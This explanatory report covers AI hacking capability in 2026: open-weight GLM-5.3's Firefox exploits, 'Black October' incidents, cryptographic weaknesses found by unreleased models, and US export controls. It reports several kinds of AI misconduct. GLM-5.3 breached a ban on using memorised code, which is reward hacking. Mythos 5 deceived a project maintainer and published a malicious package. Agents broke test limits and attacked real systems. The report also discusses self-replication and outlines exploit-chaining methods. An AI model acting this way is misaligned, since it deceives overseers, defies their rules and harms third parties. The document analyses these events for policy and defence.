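Another developer can reproduce a capability without seeing the original model. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. How a model will behave is harder to predict, because it depends on which tasks the developer sets in training, what the developer rewards, and whether that ever includes stopping. The differences between Anthropic's three models, and between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests, suggest that equally skilled models can behave quite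 differently. An open model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 could therefore behave better or worse than Mythos 5.

There is still reason to expect some of the same conduct, because developers train agents by rewarding finished tasks, and any developer that checks only the result will sometimes reward cheating. The Decoder reported that METR documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. OpenAI now uses graders that also check how an agent completed a task and give credit for stopping when a task is broken. A rival that reproduces the skill has to do this work itself.

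Distillation might be an exception. A model trained on records of another model's work could pick up that model's habits along with its skills, but none of these incidents tests that possibility.

The absence of outside safeguards, by contrast, certainly carries over to open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI switched off filters and monitors for a test, and a private user of an open model starts without them. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured came from instructions and software around the model, not from its weights. A careful business can build similar protection around an open model, but someone has to know it is needed and maintain it.

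### Irregular tests GLM-5.3

Irregular's October evaluation of GLM-5.3 gives some direct evidence on an open model. The company tested the published version on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, which required a model to choose a route, link several steps and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three of them and refused none, Pogorelec reported. In the three it completed, it moved through simulated networks and coordinated actions across several machines.

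GLM-5.3 broke the rules in separate tests, in which Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked the model to find them. A model that has memorised the original code can take a short cut by recalling it and looking for differences. At first no rule forbade this, and recalled code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular then explicitly banned the model from writing out memorised code, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced it word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

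Irregular interpreted these breaches as reward hacking, the same fault that OpenAI found behind the Hugging Face break-in. The comparison is reasonable, but a ban on using its own memory may be unusually hard for a model to follow. GLM-5.3 produces code from the same weights whether it has memorised the code or worked it out, and it may not reliably tell the two apart. A ban on attacking certain machines is much clearer. The result is a good reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 will follow restrictions, but weak evidence that it would attack outsiders to finish a task.

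It also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is worse than closed models. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, and the Claude and GPT models broke more serious limits in July. Irregular advised organisations to test how well the model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its answers.

### Misconduct outside a laboratory

Each laboratory could stop its agents once it understood what was happening. AISI shut down its runs within an hour, Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI locked away the research model's weights. OpenAI then delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, as Axios reported in August, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. The companies could also review earlier runs, and Anthropic found its three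 victims only because it had kept the records of all its hacking evaluations.

If a privately run copy of an open model did the same, only the person running it would have the records or be able to switch it off, and that person might be asleep or not understand the logs. The developer could not pause or recall the copy and might not hear of the incident.

An outbreak on the scale of July's is less likely to start on one person's machine. The July outbreak involved about 1,200 agents, and those with very large reasoning budgets drove most of it. Few private users would pay for that, although a company might. The attempt on the open-source project at AISI needed much less, since a single agent did most of the work.

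Some defences work no matter who runs the model. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code did not need to know where it came from, and the public registry automatically removed the package that Mythos 5 published there. AISI therefore recommends ordinary security measures and more caution with code from strangers.

### Whether an open model could copy itself

A misbehaving model would be much harder to stop if it could install itself on other machines. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open-weight models software tools and told each to make a separate, working copy of itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%.

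The experiment measured whether the models could follow such an instruction, not whether they would do the same thing without one. It also left out much of what a model would need to keep running in the outside world. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, covers more of this, including obtaining computing power and money, copying weights out of a protected system, and keeping a copy running. The best model at the time, the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task when given ten attempts at each task, but it did worse on harder versions.

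These results are old, and models have since become far better at operating computers. Getting the weights was always easier for an open model, because they are on a public website and it doesn't have to steal them. The main obstacle is finding somewhere to run. A copy of a model as large as GLM-5.3 would need a server with several expensive chips. An agent would have to pay for a server or hijack one, and the owner of a hijacked server would probably notice the load. Anthropic reported that no Claude model had copied itself out in the company's three incidents.

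### The case that open weights help

The worst incidents of 2026 all came from closed models running on systems that their developers or official testers controlled. Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face, and it hindered the response. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with a leading American closed model, but its safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

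Open weights also make this kind of conduct easier to study. After the July incidents, AISI could not say when its agents had recognised that they were acting in the real world. To answer such a question, researchers need to run the same model many times under slightly different conditions, and perhaps examine its internal activity. For a closed model, they need the developer's permission. Anthropic offered METR all the transcripts and limited access to the models, which is generous by the industry's standards, but it set the terms. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat Irregular's tests on GLM-5.3.

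These are good arguments for research access, but the record of incidents does not show that open models behave better. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were running the most capable models at large scale on very hard hacking tasks, and they had logs to search and a reputation for openness to protect. If a private user's open model attacked a stranger's server, neither the user nor the victim might ever know, and the user would have little reason to announce it if they did.

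### Theft of weights

Containment can also fail if somebody steals the weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five levels of security for them, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. In one of its examples, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state might have more than an 80% chance.

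On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, which should be enough against ordinary criminals but not against a state with advanced espionage. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. newmoney's *Financial Times* noted that the rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack and does not mean that anyone has stolen a model.

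On-the-record statements provide better evidence. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had also admitted in its August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic had little to gain from admitting its own weaknesses.

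The same warning had appeared in April 2025, when TIME's *Exclusive Report* described a study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. The study found that the leading American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Gladstone had heard of one attack on a large technology company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property.

Stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more closely and giving fewer employees access to the weights. These measures slow development, which is presumably why competing companies have put them off. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the government should require them to do more. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reported that Anthropic called for more investment and cooperation with the government, and that OpenAI said it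 protected its models in several layers.

The day after the report, the two companies disclosed that models still in testing had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. This gave thieves a possible new reason to want those models. In their joint statement, which Newsit (2026) printed in full, the companies said there was no immediate danger to the public and that newer encryption standards were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings and strengthened security around their most powerful models.

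Anyone can use a published model, but a state that stole the weights of Mythos 5 would probably keep them to itself. Criminals would gain nothing at first, but neither would defenders or independent researchers, who might not know of the theft for years. The thief would have the exact model, including whatever disposition led it to invent people and lie to a maintainer, without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic runs around it. Level 3 security can therefore support a policy of keeping such a model from criminals for a few months, but not one of keeping it from China.

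## October to December 2026: what followed the release of GLM-5.3

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, people on both sides of the dispute over open models predicted what would happen if anyone could download a similar model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, so by the autumn there was some evidence for judging those predictions. There was also a run of serious security flaws and break-ins in October, but AI's role in them was often unclear.

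### The predictions made in spring

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, made the most specific forecast in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He thought open-weight models would take about six months to catch up at finding software flaws. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to find and exploit flaws cheaply, without leaving traces for the police.

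Stamos was nearly right about the timing, since GLM-5.3 came out about six weeks before his six months were up. Some later forecasts were less accurate. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* reported in July that a co-founder of Z.ai had promised a Chinese model to match Mythos before the end of the year, while the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. In August, Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face* correctly stated that no open-weight model had yet reached that level of hacking ability.

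The forecasts of harm were vaguer. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, expected chaos because attackers would be able to exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert (2026) collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to show what he had been arguing against.

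Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and favours open models, had expected in April that a model like Mythos would give the best attackers better tools without arming every teenager on the internet. He based this partly on cost, guessing in the newsletter that an open model of this kind might have 8 trillion parameters, need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost some $10,000 a day to run. He also expected open models to take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones could do.

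Lambert called these figures rough, and GLM-5.3 beat both. It has less than a tenth as many parameters as he assumed and fits on one server with eight B200 chips, which rented for about $1,600 to $1,800 a day in the autumn. It also came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The cost argument is therefore much less reassuring than it was in April. But Lambert also had doubts because he didn't know how bad the world's software was, or how much of it defenders could repair with a few months' private access to Mythos.

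### What would prove either side right

In early October, Lambert went further, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a step change in risk. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

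Lambert also said he would be proved wrong if the current open models crippled computer infrastructure and did a new kind of harm, which he thought people who feared open models were in effect predicting. Long failures of power, payments or hospitals in many places at once would confirm that prediction. He would be right if attacks became more frequent but stayed of a familiar kind, and companies and governments could cope with them.

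Both sides expected more attacks, so a rise alone does not settle the dispute. Its size and timing are better evidence. The table assumes that serious incidents were already growing by 5% a month and shows how many there would be for every 100 at the start.

| What the open model does | After 2 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 180 |
| Acceleration: growth rises to 10% a month | 121 | 314 |
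| Step change: incidents triple at once | 331 | 539 |

Two months of records would show a tripling, but they could hardly distinguish an acceleration from no effect. The quiet September that Lambert pointed to was therefore some evidence against a sudden disaster, but almost none about a gradual one. Even the evidence against a sudden disaster is uncertain, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims often discover a break-in months later.

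GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect test of his claim about April. By the time its weights came out, Anthropic's partners had spent more than four months repairing their software with Mythos Preview, and some defenders had moved on to a stronger model. Attackers who got Mythos in April would have faced software without those repairs. A calm autumn could mean either that an open Mythos would have done little harm or that the restriction worked.

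### Epoch AI turns Firefox's fixes into attacks

Epoch AI ran the most direct test of how well GLM-5.3 could attack software that was in use at the time. Its researchers gave the model details of one version of a browser and the changes programmers had since made to its public code. GLM-5.3 had to work out which changes fixed security flaws, choose flaws it could use and build an attack from them. To succeed, the attack had to read a file on the computer of anyone who opened a certain web page.

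Such an attack normally needs more than one flaw, because a browser handles each page in a sandbox, a restricted process that can't reach the user's files. The attacker uses one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out of it.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, according to the Russian-language report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. It failed against Chrome, even after Epoch AI spent about $100,000.

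TecnoAndroid's *Firefox violato da un’IA cinese open con appena 1.000 euro* describes the attacks as using only flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its public code. The Russian report adds that the flaw that let the model out of the sandbox was unpublished, and that GLM-5.3 found it from scratch each time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI had reported it. The model thus combined information from published fixes with a zero-day it found itself.

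The six successes are less independent than they look, because all of them used the same way out. An attacker who wanted to repeat the experiment after 27 October would have to find another one. But finding the same unpublished flaw six times was not luck, and other people with the same model could presumably have found it too. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview. Unless programmers introduced this flaw afterwards, it had gone unnoticed in one of the most thorough searches anyone made during the head start.

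Anthropic had run a similar test in June with the restricted model, Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (an N-day is a flaw that is already public) reports that the model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also turned 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows into attacks that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code.

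Six out of six sounds better than 8 out of 18, but the two tests count different things. Anthropic counted patches, while Epoch AI counted versions of the browser, and a new version may fix many flaws. An attacker needs only one that works. If each patch gave a 44% chance of an exploit, as in Anthropic's test, and a version contained five independent patches, the chance that at least one would work is

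1 − (1 − 0.44)^5 ≈ 0.95

GLM-5.3 could therefore be worse than Mythos Preview on any single patch and still break nearly every version.

Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* cautions that the researchers prepared the environment and conditions in advance, so the result does not mean that any user could do the same. Lambert pointed out that a criminal would also have to get people to visit the malicious page. These are real obstacles for a beginner, but much smaller ones for a criminal group that already sends phishing messages and can hire a programmer.

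Such a group could avoid Z.ai's servers at little extra cost. Renting eight B200 chips for 12 to 48 hours cost roughly $800 to $3,600 at autumn prices.

### What this asks of software makers

The patch gap was less dangerous when few people could turn a published fix into an exploit and the work was slow. If a fix reaches users G days after it appears in public code, and an attacker needs E days to turn it into an exploit, people who install updates promptly are exposed for

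G − E days

or not at all if E is larger than G. With a gap of ten days and an attacker who needs three weeks, they are safe. If the attacker needs only two days, they are exposed for eight.

Mozilla released a new version about once a week during the experiment. If the fix entered the public code soon after one release, an attacker who needed two days of work would still have most of the week left before the next.

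Epoch AI advised software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. They can do this by releasing updates more often or by keeping a security fix out of the public code and test versions until the update is ready. Epoch AI also advised against publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine.

These measures have drawbacks. A rushed update may break something else, and volunteers can't check fixes that an open-source project hides. A browser can update itself, but a hospital or factory may have to test a patch before installing it on every machine. For them, the gap continues long after the software maker has released the patch.

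Some well-maintained programs are still harder to attack than others. Epoch AI spent a hundred times as much on trying to attack Chrome as on a single Firefox attack and failed, though a better model might succeed. However, Anthropic's researchers had used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build an exploit for an out-of-date copy of Chrome for about $20, so much of Chrome's protection seems to depend on users having the latest version.

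### Black October

In the third week of October, so many security problems became public that people in the industry began to call the month "Black October". The most important was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take control of a server remotely. PHP is used by about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known.

Defenders found them first. The security company Calif used OpenAI's best models through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and Google's security company Wiz used its own models. Sundararajan, who teaches computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, notes in *Black October* that people had suspected such an attack was possible as early as 2004 but had never got one to work.

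Details of the attack leaked before the patch was ready. OpenAI announced the same day that it had found critical flaws in PHP, and the announcement spread the news well beyond security specialists. The PHP Foundation issued its fix on 21 October, but the fix did not cover older versions, so volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý had to write patches for those.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had seen thousands of users try to exploit the flaws ten hours before the official announcement, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). Attempts later reached the millions. Governments and companies in the United States and Britain took websites offline while they installed the patch, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners of PHP sites to update at once. Cloudflare counted attempts,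 many of which would have failed, so its figure does not show how many servers attackers took over.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes several other attacks in the same week. On 19 October, Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Two days later, Microsoft said a hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks aimed at hundreds of organisations. Microsoft also issued its largest software update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws.

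Other incidents had no clear connection with AI. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* traced how social media users grouped different events under one label. For example, attackers tampered with the update servers for the backup program AOMEI Backupper between April and July. Reports appeared in October, but the attack had ended before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

The table sorts the main cases by what the public accounts established.

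| Case | What happened | Part played by AI | Reported link to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Defenders found two flaws; attackers then tried to use them | Calif and Wiz found the flaws with AI | None |
| Microsoft's update | Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws | Claude apparently helped to find many of them | None |
| Break-ins at over 100 companies | A criminal attacked them | AI agents did the hacking | None |
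| ARTEX | A hacker targeted hundreds of organisations | An AI tool automated the attacks | None |
| Attacks on Japanese and South Korean companies | Many companies came under attack | Security executives blamed AI | None |
| French supermarkets | Someone attacked refrigeration systems | Speculation only | None |
| GitLab | The company fixed a flaw of the highest severity | Not specified | None |
| LiteLLM, a program for using language models | Someone tampered with one version; it went into quarantine within hours | Not specified | None |
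| eMudhra, which issues digital certificates | A researcher reported weak secret keys | Not specified | None |
| AOMEI Backupper | Attackers tampered with updates from April to July | Not specified | None |

AI clearly contributed to Black October, in finding flaws and in carrying out attacks. But none of the reports named GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model as the attacker's tool. Where they identified the model used to find a flaw, defenders had used one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Wiz.

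Researchers at the security company Claroty tested the same kind of refrigeration system as the one attacked in the French case and, with AI assistance, had working exploits in 28 minutes for about $6. This proves that a criminal could have used AI, but not that this one did, and systems with such weak protection would also have been easy to attack by hand.

The number of published flaws is also a poor measure of harm. Google's threat researchers found that the number published per month had doubled during 2026, and they attributed the rise to AI. Somebody reported each of these flaws, usually to let the software's maker fix it, so a steep rise may mean that defenders are clearing a backlog. More published flaws also give attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 more fixes to study.

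People who ran security companies and AI laboratories were alarmed. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, said that things would get much worse and that defenders had to hold on for about 18 months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer believed that the industry could simply patch every bug. He thought models might find flaws nobody expects a hacker to find, for example in the hardware itself. Stamos had described this in April as the pessimistic possibility. Defenders can eventually fix a large but finite number of flaws, but not if each new model reveals a kind nobody had imagined.

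Sundararajan was suspicious of these warnings, because AI companies can sell the defence against a danger that their own products helped create, and several were preparing to sell shares to the public. These commercial interests are a good reason to discount the more dramatic language, but they don't account for the emergency patch for PHP, which the PHP Foundation and the NSA also considered urgent.

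### Why attacks with a private model are hard to trace

Investigators usually begin with what an attacker leaves behind, such as malicious code, network addresses and records from the victim's machines. These can show that an attack moved unusually fast or hit hundreds of targets at once, which suggests automation. They rarely show which model wrote the code, because an exploit does the same thing whether a person, Claude or GLM-5.3 produced it.

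With a closed model, investigators can also ask the developer to search its records for the same code or targets. If attackers run an open model on machines they control, nobody else has such records. The attackers may also have fine-tuned the model, so that the patterns in its output no longer match the original's.

The public record underrepresents attacks with privately run open models because investigators are less likely to identify the model used. Suppose criminals carried out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with privately run open ones. If investigators could identify the model in 40% of the first group but only 4% of the second, the public would hear of 40 attacks with closed models and 4 with open ones. The lack of a known GLM-5.3 attack in October is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

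Nor is it evidence that there were many. By October attackers could also use stolen accounts, tricks that get past a closed model's safeguards, weaker open models and their own skill. Attributing the rise in attacks to open weights requires showing that these other means would not have been enough to cause it.

The difficulty affects only part of the dispute. If criminals shut down a country's hospitals, everyone would know about the attack, even without knowing which model the criminals had used. Lambert's claim that there had been no step change in overall harm can therefore be checked, though how much open weights contributed to the harm that did occur may never be known precisely.

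### Lambert's revision and the reply from his critics

Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after what he called a steady barrage of criticism. He largely stood by his earlier view but said he was nervous about it, and he reminded readers that he was not a security expert.

His main concession was that "fine" had been the wrong word. He now expected the software industry to have to change how it works, at considerable expense and with some turbulence. He gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had spoken of a new period of instability, and he judged Mowshowitz's warning of chaos more reasonable than Wiblin's talk of disaster. He thought the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital products, and he was watching to see whether public infrastructure would go down.

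Some critics had told Lambert that nobody serious ever predicted a true disaster, but at least one prominent person, Wiblin, did. Anthropic was more careful, warning of what could happen without giving a date. Lambert replied that what matters is how the public and the government understand a warning. This is a fair complaint about how people communicate, but a forecast is not wrong because listeners exaggerate it.

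Lambert did not think the October incidents counted strongly against his position. He described overworked response teams as a sign that the system was working. He also mentioned a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but thought the cryptocurrency industry was a poor indicator because hackers had been robbing it for years.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had found the same events much less reassuring a day earlier in *AI #192*. He agreed that there had been no major damage, which he attributed to researchers and authorised testers being behind most of the important hacks. In one, testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software. He thought everyone was living on "borrowed time" and that criminals would eventually exploit such flaws before researchers and testers did.

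The two therefore agreed on most of the facts. Lambert saw people finding problems and dealing with them, as they usually do, while Mowshowitz saw how many important systems an attacker could have entered. PHP2Shell supports both readings. Defenders found flaws that may have been two decades old, but criminals were trying to use them before the patch came out. A few more incidents like it would be more informative than either argument, especially if attackers found the flaws first.

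The Center for AI Safety described how Mowshowitz's fear might come true. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, attackers could for a time know of many serious flaws that nobody has time to patch. The figures from Anthropic's own programme fit this description closely, since most of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November.

The argument continued that month at the Web Summit in Lisbon, where Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation answered a claim by Anthropic's Guillaume Princen. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quoted Princen as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Gilbert replied that closed models have vulnerabilities too, and that people can fix the ones they can see. His answer is useful to a business that wants to run an open model safely,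 but it doesn't address criminals who use one against somebody else. Calling the risk a matter of definition, as Princen did, doesn't establish how large it is.

### Unreleased models find weaknesses in cryptography

On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on cryptography based on work by an unreleased version of Claude. Two days later, the NSA warned that discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from those in the papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

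Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve without a secret key. If a program uses encryption wrongly, its maker can correct the program. But a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that relies on the same problem, even those with no mistakes, and the only remedy is to move to a different kind of encryption.

| | Anthropic's papers of 30 November | Findings announced on 2 and 5 December |
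|---|---|---|
| Found by | An unreleased Claude model | Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What they concern | Lattice problems, the basis of the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet today |
| Effect on the new standards | Anthropic has slightly less long-term confidence in the mathematics | None, according to the companies |
| What is public | The method | That the weaknesses exist, but not how the models found them |

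The new standards are called post-quantum cryptography because they are meant to withstand quantum computers, which are still in development and could solve some of today's problems quickly. Anthropic had found a new way to attack lattice problems with a quantum computer. Outside experts thought it far from practical. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said it would need unrealistic computing resources, as The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reported. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had not improved on the known attacks against the standards.

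Outsiders could not assess the other findings in the same way. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics, and that the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected methods or say how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

An encryption method can also have a weakness and still be impractical to break. Elliptic-curve encryption with 256-bit keys, which much internet traffic uses, takes about 2^128 steps to break with the best publicly known attack on ordinary computers. If a model found an attack that needed only 2^110 steps, it would be about 260,000 times faster, and cryptographers would take it very seriously. But a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need some 40 million years to complete it. Experts who spoke about the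 NSA's warning thought AI was adding to the risk for older methods such as this one, though neither company has said whether elliptic-curve encryption is among the methods affected.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA told operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to the new standards immediately, and to isolate and monitor equipment they couldn't fix at once. On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption. The instructions and the statement are consistent if the danger is real but some way off, because replacing encryption takes years.

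According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, operators have to find every place where they use the old encryption methods, buy equipment that supports the new ones and replace hardware that can't. The NSA also wants systems whose encryption can easily be changed again, which seems wise when a model has just raised a small doubt about the new encryption.

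Secrecy can help protect only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A medical record sent in December 2026 that must stay private for ten years is at risk if anyone breaks its encryption before the end of 2036, even if the hospital has since upgraded its encryption.

By announcing the findings, the companies also told rivals that there was something to find, but few organisations would have hurried to upgrade without an announcement. The companies argued that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reported that both companies were also adding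 safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on encryption.

### When an open model might find them too

AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models on hacking tasks in 2026. If the same lag applied to cryptography, when an open model could match this ability would depend on the date from which the lag is counted. AISI counts from a closed model's release, but these models had not been released when the companies announced their findings, and the date of the discovery is secret. The first and third starting dates below are examples.

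| Starting point | Open model after 4 months | Open model after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| The models could do it by 5 September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| The joint statement of 5 December 2026 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| A public release on 5 March 2027 | July 2027 | October 2027 |

These dates depend on the assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Finding a new result in mathematics takes a different skill from writing an exploit, and AISI warned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat a sudden jump. General tests with private questions put open models 8 to 10 months behind, which would move the middle row to between August and October 2027. Even an equally able model might need a lot of computing time and expert guidance to find the same weakness. However, GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than most people had forecast.

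OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, so they might finish before an open model caught up, even on some of the shorter estimates, but most other organisations would not. An executive order had already brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) gives the start of 2031 as the shared goal of American and British authorities.

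The lag would also stop mattering if the findings leaked. An attacker needs a capable model to discover a mathematical shortcut, but once somebody has written it down, anyone with enough computing power can use it without the model.

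## June to December 2026: the United States considers restricting open weights

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent a letter using its export-control powers to bar every foreign national from using either model. Both models went offline as a result. The government could not withdraw an open-weight model this way, and from July officials, companies and lawyers argued about what it could do instead and whether it should.

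### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

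Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code.

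If those results are right, the trick gave attackers nothing new, and withdrawing Fable 5 because of it protected nobody. NTIA had applied the same marginal-risk reasoning to open weights in 2024. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but the government gave no public explanation that anyone could check it against.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models before release |
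| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | Date OpenAI set for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |

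*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that the exception of 26 June covered "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The exception let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fable 5 came back with an extra classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

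A bipartisan group of House members wrote to the administration on 18 June to ask what its reasons were and whether other companies should expect the same treatment, Duncan (2026) reported in *The Washington Post*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

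### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter after Bloomberg published it. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

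The harder problem was whether giving foreigners access to Fable 5 counted as an "export". Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 send prompts and receive answers without ever seeing the weights. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

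Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train a copy, so access amounts to release. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software, where a skilled programmer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from the version that computers run. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of the source code. The essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

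Giving someone a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology, since the weights contain nearly everything needed to run the model. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, and weights that anyone can download seem to qualify. The Commerce Department therefore has its best legal argument for restricting weights while the developer still holds them privately, and loses much of that argument once they are published.

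An earlier rule made the same distinction. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models. Reddie noted that open weights were exempt from such licensing because nobody could practically contain them after publication. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, but National Law Review pointed out that Commerce had only stopped enforcing it and that the text was still in the regulations in July 2026. Commerce could therefore revive controls on closed weights without writing a new rule. It had promised a replacement by 30 September.

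### Government approval for OpenAI's customers

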